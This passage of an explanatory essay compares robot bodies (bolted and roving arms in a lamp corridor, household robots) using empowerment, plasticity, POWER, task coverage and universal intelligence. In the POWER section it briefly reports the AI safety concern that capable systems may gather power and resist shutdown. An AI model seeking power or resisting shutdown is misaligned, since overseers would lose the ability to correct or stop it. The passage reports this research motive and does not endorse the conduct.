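We estimate empowerment as the average $\sum_v p_v d_v$, divided by $\ln 2$ to convert it to bits. The algorithm repeats these steps until the estimate barely changes.

In the example with 100 actions, each action starts with probability 0.01, so state 1 has probability 0.99 and state 2 has probability 0.01. For the last action, $e^{d}$ is $1/0.01 = 100$, and for each of the others it is $1/0.99$. The last action's weight becomes $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. The other 99 actions have a combined weight of $0.99 \times (1/0.99)$, which is also 1. After normalising, the last action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest. The algorithm reaches the answer in one round here, but most noisy problems take more.

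Jung and colleagues also work through a small environment with three states and two actions. Once in state 3, the agent stays there whatever it does. In state 2, its first action decides between two results, but most longer sequences of actions end in state 3. If the agent chooses evenly among all sequences, the effective number of results it can select (2 raised to the mutual information in bits) falls from 2 after one step to 1.14 after five. Capacity gives 2 at every horizon, because the best mix of actions leaves out useless sequences.

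From state 1, the effective number rises from 1.71 after one step to 2.17 after two, then falls to 2.02 after five. Empowerment can fall as the horizon grows because it depends only on the final observation, and the agent may not be able to keep what it achieved earlier. The number of states an agent can reach within a time limit, by contrast, never falls as the limit grows. State 3 has zero empowerment at every horizon, like a robot that has broken down permanently.

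### Faulty lamps

Suppose now that each lamp in the corridor ends up in the wrong state 8% of the time, independently of the others. The arms see the final states correctly. For one lamp that an arm can set, the best mix is to choose lit and dark equally often. The capacity is

$$1 - \big[-0.08\log_2 0.08 - 0.92\log_2 0.92\big] \approx 1 - 0.402 = 0.598 \text{ bits}$$

With enough time, the roving arm can set all five lamps, so its empowerment is $5 \times 0.598 \approx 2.99$ bits, down from 5. This is slightly less than the 3 bits of a long bolted arm whose lamps never fail. The roving arm can still attempt four times as many patterns, but it no longer reliably produces the one it attempts. If the long bolted arm's lamps are equally faulty, its empowerment is only 1.79 bits, which is less than the roving arm's.

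Reachable sets and guarantees could not separate the arms here, because every pattern can occur whatever an arm does and none is certain.

Empowerment also distinguishes the arms when the power might fail, a possibility that made all their guarantees equal. If there is a 1% chance that the power fails at the end and leaves every lamp dark, the long-run empowerment of the roving, long bolted and short bolted arms is 4.92, 2.93 and 0.96 bits respectively. The roving arm's best mix uses the all-dark pattern about 2.3% of the time, rather than the 3.1% of an even mix, because the power cut sometimes produces that pattern too.

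Near-duplicates such as the 40 dimmer settings also count for less when noise makes them hard to tell apart. If a light meter reads every setting correctly, the short bolted arm with the dimmer has $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, which is more than the roving arm's 5. Now suppose the reading is equally likely to be one setting too low, correct, or one too high. Readings for settings 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 40 never overlap. No mix of settings does better than using these 14 equally often, so the arm's empowerment is $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits.

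This means choosing a meter instead of deciding how similar two brightness levels are. Jung and colleagues encountered the same issue in simulations of physical systems whose variables change smoothly. Without noise, almost every action leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is always at its maximum. They added a little random noise, which can represent the limited precision of a robot's motors or sensors. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting the noise or resolution and keeping it the same for every system in a comparison. Even then, a very precise sensor can add many bits to a robot's empowerment for differences nobody cares about.

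### Agents that look before they act

The original definition doesn't allow the agent to react to what it sees along the way. Suppose the short bolted arm has two steps, and lamp 3 flips between them with probability one half. The arm cannot control the lamp's final state if it plans both steps in advance, but it can if it checks the lamp before the second step and toggles it if it is in the wrong state.

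Philippe Capdepuy extended empowerment to agents that react in this way. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write his version as

$$\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda, e) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

where $e$ is the environment and $\Lambda$ is the set of policies that the agent could follow. Each term measures how much the actions so far add to what the earlier observations already tell us about the next one. The sum is known as directed information because it measures influence in one direction, from actions to observations.

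This version also differs from the original in counting every observation, not only the last. In the corridor, the short bolted arm can toggle lamp 3 or leave it alone at every step, and each choice shows up in the next observation. Over eleven steps, it can produce $2^{11}$ different observation sequences, so it has 11 bits instead of 1. The long bolted arm chooses among four visible results at each step and has 22 bits. If position counts as an observation, the roving arm has 21.2 bits, slightly fewer than the long bolted arm, because the roving arm has only three actions at either end of the corridor.

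Nothing in the corridor happens by chance, so the ability to react makes no difference there. The ranking changes only because the observations along the way are counted. An arm that flashes a single lamp in Morse code can send a long message, which raises its score when every observation counts. The original version is more suitable if we care about the arrangement of lamps at the end, and by that measure the roving arm is well ahead after eleven steps.

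The set $\Lambda$ is where the body comes in. Abel and colleagues note that a robot's physical form, its memory or its computing budget can restrict the policies available to it. The maximum over a smaller set can't be larger than the maximum over a set that contains it:

$$\Lambda_{\text{anchored}} \subseteq \Lambda_{\text{mobile}} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathfrak{E}(\Lambda_{\text{anchored}}, e) \le \mathfrak{E}(\Lambda_{\text{mobile}}, e)$$

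Bolting down the roving arm only removes the policies that move it, so doing this can't increase its empowerment. As before, this containment argument doesn't rank the roving arm against the long bolted arm, and it doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' sanding carts, because locking their wheels also changed the effects of the arm's commands.

Abel and colleagues give an example in which an agent's control depends on its location. A mouse lives in a row of $n+1$ rooms, each with a light and a lever, and sees only the light in its current room. In room $i$, counting from 0 at the left, the lever controls the light with probability $i/n$. Otherwise, a random process sets the light. The lever therefore does nothing in the leftmost room but gives the mouse full control of the light in the rightmost. A mobile mouse can gain this control by walking to the rightmost room, but a mouse fixed there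 from the start already has it. Being able to move is therefore most valuable to an agent that starts in a bad place or doesn't know in advance which place will be good.

### Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

The light can influence the mouse in the leftmost room even though the mouse cannot influence the light. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, which measures in bits how much the observations affect the actions. An agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity. They show that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over it, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, because the definitions treat the two sides symmetrically. They also speculate that a system counts as an agent only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero.

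A particular agent $\lambda$ cannot have the highest possible value of both at once. Over the same $n$ steps,

$$\mathfrak{E}(\lambda, e) + \mathfrak{P}(\lambda, e) \;\le\; n\,\min\{\log_2|\mathcal{O}|,\ \log_2|\mathcal{A}|\}$$

where $\mathfrak{P}$ is plasticity, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions. (The published theorem multiplies by the last step number minus the first, which is one less than the number of steps and would make the bound zero for a single step.) The proof shows that the two quantities add up to the total mutual information between the actions and the observations. This total can't exceed the information that either sequence could hold. With four actions and eleven steps, the limit is 22 bits. A long bolted arm that chooses its actions at random reaches it by influence alone, which leaves no room for plasticity.

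In the corridor, plasticity is always zero, even for an arm whose program checks the lamps before every move. Abel and colleagues prove that the same holds in every deterministic environment. The agent's past actions determine what it will observe, so the observations give it no new information.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) searched for policies that maximize plasticity. In a test environment with two states and two actions, the policy they found had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In another, with a noisy room and a predictable one, the agent went to the noisy room, where its actions had no effect on its next position. Lucas and Precup call this work preliminary, but it suggests that plasticity would be a bad measure of range by itself, since an agent can increase it by going where it has no control.

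Their policy was deterministic, which helps explain the zero. Its observations fully determined its actions, so the actions carried no additional information. The same would be true of a factory robot that follows its program perfectly, however much it builds. The $\mathfrak{E}(\lambda, e)$ in the trade-off describes the influence of one policy, whereas empowerment as a measure of a body takes the maximum over all the policies that the body allows. A robot's program can therefore have high plasticity without reducing what its body could do, so the trade-off is not an argument against giving a responsive robot wheels.

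### Long horizons and the cost of calculation

The horizon has to suit the comparison. Over a single step, an agent in a tiny cell can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, as long as the walls are at least one step away. Over 100 steps, the agent in the 10 by 10 maze could reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment would be $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do anything has no reason to prefer one place to another. Detailed sensors can also make empowerment the same everywhere. If the agent also sensed every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different observation, and empowerment would depend only on the number of sequences.

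A flat landscape is a serious problem for an agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go, but less serious for comparing bodies. Over a long horizon, the roving arm has 5 bits wherever in the corridor it starts, while the long bolted arm still has 3 and the short one 1. However, a long horizon can hide differences in speed between bodies, as it did with LaValle's two cars.

Long horizons also require more computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. The roving arm has about 2.4 million possible sequences of eleven steps. Jung and colleagues report that the computation required by their version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm grows with the square of the number of sequences, which would be about 6 trillion here. We don't need the algorithm for the faultless corridor because we can count patterns directly, but we can't do that for most realistic problems.

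One approximation, impoverished empowerment, considers all sequences of a few steps, keeps only those that contribute most to empowerment and extends them by another few steps. For worlds without chance, Salge and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2014, which is to try a random sample of sequences and count the different results. The estimate approaches the true value from below because the only possible error is to miss some results. If there are ten equally likely results, fewer than 50 samples give a good estimate. If one result has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 100 samples find fewer than seven of the ten on average.

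Such sampling can be biased against mobile agents. Only 8 of the roving arm's 2.4 million eleven-step sequences light all five lamps, because the arm has to travel to both ends without wasting a step. A small random sample would almost always miss that pattern and so underestimate the roving arm's empowerment. A sample of the same size would find all 8 of the long bolted arm's patterns and measure its empowerment correctly.

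### Empowerment per joule

None of these figures takes into account how much energy the agent uses. Takahashi and Hayashi propose dividing empowerment by the expected energy cost of the actions, and choosing the mix of actions that makes the ratio as large as possible:

$$\eta^\star = \sup_{p(a_{1:T})} \frac{I(A_{1:T};\,O_T)}{\mathbb{E}[c(A_{1:T})]} \quad \text{bits per joule}$$

Here $c$ is the energy, in joules, that a sequence of actions uses, and $\sup$ is the highest value the ratio can approach.

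The ratio stops being a useful measure if doing nothing uses no energy, because the arm can then raise it without limit by acting less often. Suppose that the short bolted arm uses 1 joule to toggle lamp 3 and none to wait. It gets 8.1 bits per joule if it toggles the lamp 1% of the time, and 11.4 if it toggles the lamp 0.1% of the time. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend counting all the energy the system uses during the run, including what it uses for computing, for its sensors and while idle.

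With idle energy included, which arm is more efficient depends mainly on how much energy travel takes. Suppose each arm draws 1 joule per step over eleven steps, plus 1 joule per toggle, and uses each of its lamp patterns equally often. The long bolted arm uses 12.5 joules on average for its 3 bits, or 0.24 bits per joule. If a move also takes 1 joule, the roving arm uses 16.8 joules on average for its 5 bits, or 0.30 bits per joule. If a move takes 4 joules, the roving arm gets only 0.19 bits per joule, less than the bolted arm. The two are equal at about 2.2 joules per move. Either arm could raise its ratio slightly by favouring patterns that take less energy.

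Because a ratio is so sensitive to idle energy, Takahashi and Hayashi prefer to report a curve of the highest empowerment available under each energy budget. Their worked example is about training language models, so they give no figures for a robot. But the containment argument lets us compare the curves for an arm before and after someone puts it on wheels. If the wheels use no energy when the arm stays put, the arm can still use every old mix of actions with the same energy as before, so its curve can't be lower at any budget. If the new base uses energy all the time, for example to hold its position or run extra sensors, the curve can be lower at small budgets, because the base uses some of the energy even when the arm doesn't move.

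## Measuring range by goals and tasks

A light in cell 1 counts the same toward an arm's empowerment whether or not anyone will ever want one there. Someone buying a robot usually has jobs in mind, so she may prefer to measure how well each robot could do across many possible goals. The result will depend on which goals she includes and how much weight she gives each.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. On this view, a physically restrained person has little power because restraint makes most goals harder to pursue, and much the same is true of a robot bolted to the floor. They wanted a precise definition to study the AI safety concern that highly capable systems would tend to gather power and resist shutdown whatever their goals, but the definition applies to any agent.

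A reward function $R$ represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter, so that a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total that any policy can expect to collect from state $s$. POWER averages this value over reward functions drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

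$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, it will choose the better of the two, and its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the second state but has to come straight back, it can collect the second reward only every other step. Its POWER is then

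$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

which falls towards $7/12 \approx 0.58$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent therefore gets less credit for a state that it can reach but cannot keep.

In the lamp corridor, an arm can keep any pattern by waiting. We can attach a reward to each pattern and ignore where the arm is standing. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, travel time hardly matters, and POWER approaches the expected best reward among all the patterns that the arm can ever produce. For $n$ independent, uniform rewards this is

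$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r_1,\dots,r_n)] = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The short bolted arm scores $2/3 \approx 0.67$, the long bolted arm $8/9 \approx 0.89$ and the roving arm $32/33 \approx 0.97$. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and the scores are 0.67, 0.80 and 0.67. POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so the roving arm overtakes the long bolted one at some intermediate $\gamma$.

Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for requiring an arbitrary horizon that ignores the agent's discount rate. But anyone comparing two bodies also has to choose a discount rate. A simplified version of the measure keeps the fixed horizon and scores each arm by its expected best reward among the patterns it can finish in time. With three steps, the roving arm and the long bolted arm both score 0.89, since each can produce 8 patterns.

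The starting place matters little for a mobile agent with a discount rate close to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the roving arm's POWER in cell 1 is therefore within 0.02 of its POWER in cell 3. By contrast, if the long arm were bolted down in cell 1, it could reach only lamps 1 and 2, and its long-run score would be 0.80 instead of 0.89.

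### Why more options usually mean more POWER

Turner and colleagues also compare states without settling on one reward distribution. A course of action is worth taking if it is the single best one for some reward function. If we can relabel the states so that every course of action worth taking from state $s'$ is also possible from state $s$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for "most" reward distributions. "Most" here means that if we start with any bounded distribution and form every version of it by reassigning the rewards among the states, at least as many versions give $s$ more POWER as give $s'$ more.

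In the proof, the relabelling turns each version that favours $s'$ into one that favours $s$, and it never turns two versions into the same one. The versions that favour $s'$ therefore cannot outnumber those that favour $s$.

The theorem is about states within one environment, but the same pairing works for the sets of patterns that two arms can finish by a deadline. With four steps, the roving arm can make 12 patterns and the long bolted arm can make 8, including 6 that both can make. Only the bolted arm can make 01010 and 01110. If we swap the rewards of these two patterns with those of two that only the roving arm can make, the roving arm gains any advantage the bolted arm had. The roving arm therefore does at least as well for most assignments of rewards, though not for all. With three steps, each arm can make two patterns that the other can't, so the swap works in both directions and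 neither arm has the advantage.

This sense of "most" counts every reassignment of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A customer's wishes are also not drawn at random from all possible wishes.

### Which rewards to average over

Once an arm has many patterns to choose from, further patterns barely raise its score. The roving arm can eventually make four times as many patterns as the long bolted arm, but its score is only 9% higher. In a corridor with 101 cells, it could make $2^{101}$ patterns, which would add only another 0.03 to its score.

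This saturation happens because uniform rewards make it easy to find a pattern worth nearly 1. The table below compares uniform rewards with two other ways of drawing rewards. In one, each pattern independently has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. In the other, each lamp has its own value between −1 and 1, and a pattern is worth the sum of its lit lamps' values. The figures for the bolted arms apply to three steps or more.

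| How we draw the rewards | Short bolted arm | Long bolted arm | Roving arm, 3 steps | Roving arm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, separately for each pattern | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1% chance that a pattern is worth 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| A value for each lamp, added up | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.25 |

When valuable patterns are rare, the roving arm's long-run score is more than three times the long bolted arm's. When individual lamps have value instead, the long-run scores are proportional to the number of lamps each arm can control. The arms also no longer tie at three steps, because the two patterns that only the long bolted arm can make by then both have lamps 2 and 4 lit, which is useful only if both lamps have positive values. This happens a quarter of the time. The roving arm benefits more often from being able to light lamp 1 or lamp 5.

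If the rewards of different patterns are independent draws from the same distribution, the ranking is the same as for a simple count and has the same problem with near-duplicates. The short bolted arm with the 40-setting dimmer scores $40/41 \approx 0.976$, slightly more than the roving arm's long-run 0.970. This result depends on averaging over many imaginary customers who strongly prefer brightness setting 20 to setting 21.

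Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to the distribution over reward functions. They describe a distribution that rewards only a state the agent can never leave, which gives that state the highest possible POWER. A comparison of two robots by POWER is therefore only as well justified as the choice of distribution.

### Task coverage

One way to choose a distribution is to write down the jobs. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a list of tasks and let $w_\tau$ be the weight of task $\tau$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The task coverage of a body $b$ within $T$ steps is

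$$C_T(b) = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} w_\tau \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,b \text{ can complete } \tau \text{ within } T \text{ steps}\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is still an average of best values. Each reward function in the average pays 1 for completing one task and nothing for anything else, and its probability is the weight of that task.

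If the tasks are lamp patterns with equal weights, the results depend on which patterns are on the list:

| Task list | Short bolted arm | Long bolted arm, 3 steps | Roving arm, 3 steps | Roving arm, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 patterns | 6% | 25% | 25% | 56% |
| The 8 patterns that use only lamps 2, 3 and 4 | 25% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| The 5 patterns with exactly one lit lamp | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

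With three steps, the two arms tie on the full list, the long bolted arm wins on the middle lamps and the roving arm wins on single lamps. Nothing about the arms has changed between the rows. The 6 patterns that both arms can make add the same amount to each score, so the ranking depends only on the other four. The roving arm leads if

$$w_{10000} + w_{00001} > w_{01010} + w_{01110}$$

and the long bolted arm leads if the inequality goes the other way. Suppose a customer divides her requests between the two shorter lists. The roving arm then covers more of them if over 38% of her requests come from the single-lamp list.

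With six or more steps, the roving arm can make every pattern the long bolted arm can, so the bolted arm cannot score higher on any list. With three to five steps, each arm can make some patterns that the other can't, and someone can make either arm win by listing only those. A manufacturer's claim that a robot covers 90% of tasks therefore means little until the buyer has seen the list and its weights. The weights can reflect how often people need a task or how much harm a failure would do, and they can keep near-duplicate tasks from dominating the total.

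### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing a list by including every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose rewards can't add up to more than 1, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

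Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would get a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complicated environment.

They describe the definition as very general about sensors and actuators, because the agent only exchanges abstract symbols with its environment. This generality makes the measure awkward for comparing bodies, though they do not discuss that use. The long bolted arm and the roving arm each have four commands, if an attempt to leave the corridor counts as waiting. A program that controls either arm therefore picks from the same four symbols. If the arms also share a set of observation symbols, the program has the same score whichever arm it controls, because the sum already includes both the environment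 in which a given symbol toggles lamp 3 and the one in which that symbol drives the arm left.

If each body had its own set of symbols, the two sums would cover different environments and have no obvious common scale. We could instead keep the world and its tasks fixed, change the body, and let each body run the best possible program. But that would compare average best values, as POWER and task coverage do, and we would again have to choose the world and the tasks.

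Another problem is that the weights depend on the reference machine. Switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. Even so, a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by about a thousand. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible universal intelligence if the test uses the same weights that AIXI uses for planning. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under different weights, and that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights.

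One of their constructions uses any computable policy, such as always waiting, and an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. Some reference machines give this environment a very large share of the total weight. Under those weights, a robot that always waits can outscore one that drives off at the first step, if waiting earns some reward.

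Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their examples use contrived machines. Requiring a natural machine might rule these out, but Leike and Hutter report that no agreed way of choosing one is in sight.

Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet the environments at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, which is too little to describe a kitchen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In practice, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation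 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a test is not straightforward.

### Household robots and their tasks

Roboticists work with much shorter lists. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) describes two kitchen activities, preparing breakfast and putting things away, and collects evidence of which basic actions four robots can perform. TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, can grasp and place objects, pour liquids, and open and close drawers. HSR, also wheeled, can grasp objects and open drawers, but the researchers knew of no report of it pouring. They had no evidence that Stretch, a third wheeled robot, could pour or open things. The UR3, an arm that usually stands on a bench, can grasp, place and pour.

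If pouring were the only task on the list, the bench arm would have a documented coverage of 100%, and two of the three wheeled robots would have none. But someone making breakfast also has to fetch a bowl, a spoon, a glass, a cereal box and bottles. The bench arm could do this only if somebody had already put everything within its reach. A list of basic actions can therefore hide the need for mobility, because it leaves out the travel between actions that a complete activity includes.

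Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite*, studied where objects are located in 1,000 everyday activities from an earlier benchmark. They found that the objects' heights cluster around 0.09, 0.49, 0.94 and 1.43 m. Most objects are a short horizontal distance from the nearest place where the robot can stand, but some are much further away.

A robot therefore needs vertical reach as well as wheels. The R1 robot in the study has two arms, each with a reach of 0.92 m, on a torso that can bend and squat. It can reach from the floor up to 2 m. Suppose that its shoulder stayed at one height instead, halfway between the highest and lowest clusters. Each cluster would then be 0.67 m above or below the shoulder, and the hand could reach both only if the objects were no more than

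$$\sqrt{0.92^2 - 0.67^2} \approx 0.63 \text{ m}$$

away horizontally. Wheels can bring the shoulder closer, but only until the furniture gets in the way. For objects further back on a low or high shelf, the robot has to move its shoulder up or down too. This calculation ignores the direction of the grasp, so it probably understates the need for a torso.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the robot on five activities in real, unmodified rooms. The table lists the ability they considered most important for each activity and the share of attempts that succeeded from start to finish. WB-VIMA, DP3 and RGB-DP are programs that learned from human demonstrations.

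| Activity | Most important ability | People operating the robot | WB-VIMA | DP3 | RGB-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up after a party | navigation | 68% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Take the trash outside | navigation | 76% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean the toilet | reach | 61% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Put a box on a shelf | reach | 89% | 93% | 20% | 13% |
| Lay clothes out | use of both arms | 50% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

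The researchers did not repeat these activities with the base or torso locked, so their labels don't establish what would happen without either. The activity descriptions still suggest which ones an anchored robot could attempt. Taking out the trash starts in the living room and ends outside, and cleaning up after a party means carrying bowls from a gaming table to a dishwasher. A bolted arm of this size could complete these jobs only if the start and end points were very close together. Cleaning the toilet happens in one spot, so a well-placed anchored robot with the same torso might manage it. If all five activities count equally, bolting the R1 down might therefore reduce its coverage to one or two of them, but it might make no difference if the list contained only toilet cleaning.

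A moving base can also help when the robot doesn't need to travel anywhere. The R1 opens the dishwasher by grasping the handle and driving backwards, using its whole body to pull the door. It pushes a house door open by leaning its torso forward and advancing its base. So an arm that can reach either door may still need a movable base to open it easily.

### What the body permits and what the controller has learned

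All four columns of success rates are for the same robot body. On average, people controlling it completed the activities in 69% of their attempts, WB-VIMA in 58%, DP3 in 4% and RGB-DP in 3%. If an activity counts as covered when a program has completed it at least once, the robot covers five activities with WB-VIMA and only one with either DP3 or RGB-DP. A buyer who saw only the DP3 results might conclude that wheels and a torso add very little.

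Any success, whether by a person or a program, shows that the body permits the task. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better controller might succeed. The best result for each activity therefore sets a lower limit on what the body can do. WB-VIMA slightly outperformed people on the shelf and the clothes, but it had only 15 trials per activity, so the differences may be due to chance. Upper limits require other evidence, such as a workspace map showing that no position of the joints puts the hand where it needs to be.

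A body that can do more can also be harder to control. When the R1 stands with its arms slightly extended, an error of 10° in one knee joint can move its hands by up to 14 cm. WB-VIMA predicts the base's movement first, then the torso's given the base's, and then the arms' given both, so the arms can compensate for errors lower down. DP3 and RGB-DP predict all 21 commands together. While trying to clean the toilet, DP3 kept backing the base away without adjusting the torso or arm, which left the toilet cover out of reach. When Jiang and colleagues removed the step-by-step prediction from WB-VIMA, its successes on the shelf activity fell from 14 out of 15 to 6.

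Turner and colleagues recognised a similar problem with POWER. You would buy the winning lottery ticket under some policy, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win, because you don't know which ticket it is. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states but would take far too long to discover how to reach two of them. With uniform rewards, it scores 0.50 when it acts at random, 0.75 once it can choose among the other three states, and 0.83 if it learns to reach all five.

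A roving arm whose program has never tried the move commands would also score 0.67, the same as the short bolted arm. Its body would allow a score of 0.97, and the difference measures what the program has yet to learn. Fitting wheels to an arm may therefore bring no immediate benefit. Martin notes that engineers may upgrade a robot several times during its life, and he calls for learning algorithms that could work with any body and its stream of experience.

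Researchers can measure what a body contributes by training a separate controller for each body, as Wang, Wei and colleagues did when they locked the base of their simulated robot. The result still depends on how well the training method suits each body. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) proposes a measure of this suitability called morphological intelligence, a robot's walking speed after learning minus its speed before. The researchers evolved robots for 30 generations and compared evolution alone with evolution in which each robot also learned to walk during its lifetime. With learning, the average score rose steadily over the generations, and the population evolved more quickly into large, oddly proportioned bodies with a few long limbs.

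*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) applies the same kind of score to robots that had to move towards targets. The gain from learning again grew over the generations. The best robots that evolved without learning travelled further, but those that also learned headed for the targets more efficiently. Researchers have long studied how learning and evolution affect each other. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) cites a 1996 paper on the Baldwin effect, the idea that learning during an animal's life can influence which traits its descendants inherit.

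A large gain from learning doesn't necessarily mean a body is better. Suppose one body improves from 2 to 5 cm per second and another from 6 to 8. The first has the higher morphological intelligence, but the second is faster both before and after learning. The score also depends on the learning method and how long the robot has to practise. Both experiments used a single kind of task, so they provide evidence about how quickly a body can learn to move well, but little about how many different things it could do.

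## Where the agent ends: tools, remote control and helpers

For each robot so far, the agent was clearly the arm, its base and its program, and everything else was the world. The boundary is less clear once a robot picks up a tool, sends out a cart or asks a person for help.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) retells the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can belong either to her means of acting and observing or to her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. It works like a longer arm when she feels her way across a dark room with it, but it is an object she is examining when she checks it for cracks. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a related idea, the extended mind hypothesis, that resources outside the body, such as a notebook someone relies on to remember things, can be part of that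 person's mind.

Martin uses this hypothesis to support his claim that agents can transform their bodies by co-opting outside resources. An agent that takes tools, or even other agents, into account when choosing its actions can interact with the world in new ways and accomplish more. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, for example, use stones to dig and crack nuts.

We can accept that tools add range without accepting that they become part of the agent. If a stick lies in cell 3 of the lamp corridor and the short bolted arm can use it to toggle lamp 2, the arm's reachable set includes patterns with lamp 2 lit, whether or not we count the stick as part of the arm. The distinction matters when someone moves the arm to a corridor with no stick. If the stick is part of the arm, it should move too; otherwise the arm loses every outcome that required it.

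### Memory kept in the environment

Martin and colleagues worked out a mathematical version of the notebook. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading, so a folded page tells her that she has seen it unfolded. They prove that any history $H$ with more than one observation, at least one of them an artifact, has a version $H'$ with one observation fewer that is equally informative about the next observation:

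$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

The agent can forget the earlier observation because the artifact implies it.

They then tested whether such marks help a program to learn. The program had to find a goal on a simulated grid of 13 by 13 cells, where each cell showed only a faint pattern of noise. They measured the program's memory by its number of adjustable weights per action, which ranged from 16 to 576 in the simplest design. When the shortest path to the goal was visible, a program with 16 weights collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. Programs with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal without a visible path but reached it reliably with one.

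In slides from May 2026, Martin and colleagues argue that achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of memory, which can come only from the agent or its environment, so the environment must supply whatever the smaller program lacks. But a path that researchers drew in advance also gives the program information it never got from experience, so part of the gain may come from an easier task. Random paths and geometric landmarks, which show no route to the goal, also let a program with 256 weights do at least as well as one with 400, perhaps because they make places easier to tell apart. In the experiment closest to a real notebook, the program left its own fading trail, which clearly made up for missing weights at only one program size, 256 weights.

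The trail changes what a program with little memory can learn to do, but not which cells the agent can reach. In the corridor, the roving arm can likewise tell from a lit lamp 1 that it has already been to cell 1, so its program doesn't need to remember the trip. A mobile robot that relies on such marks has to go back to read them, and it leaves part of its memory behind if it moves to another building.

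### Quantities that change with the boundary

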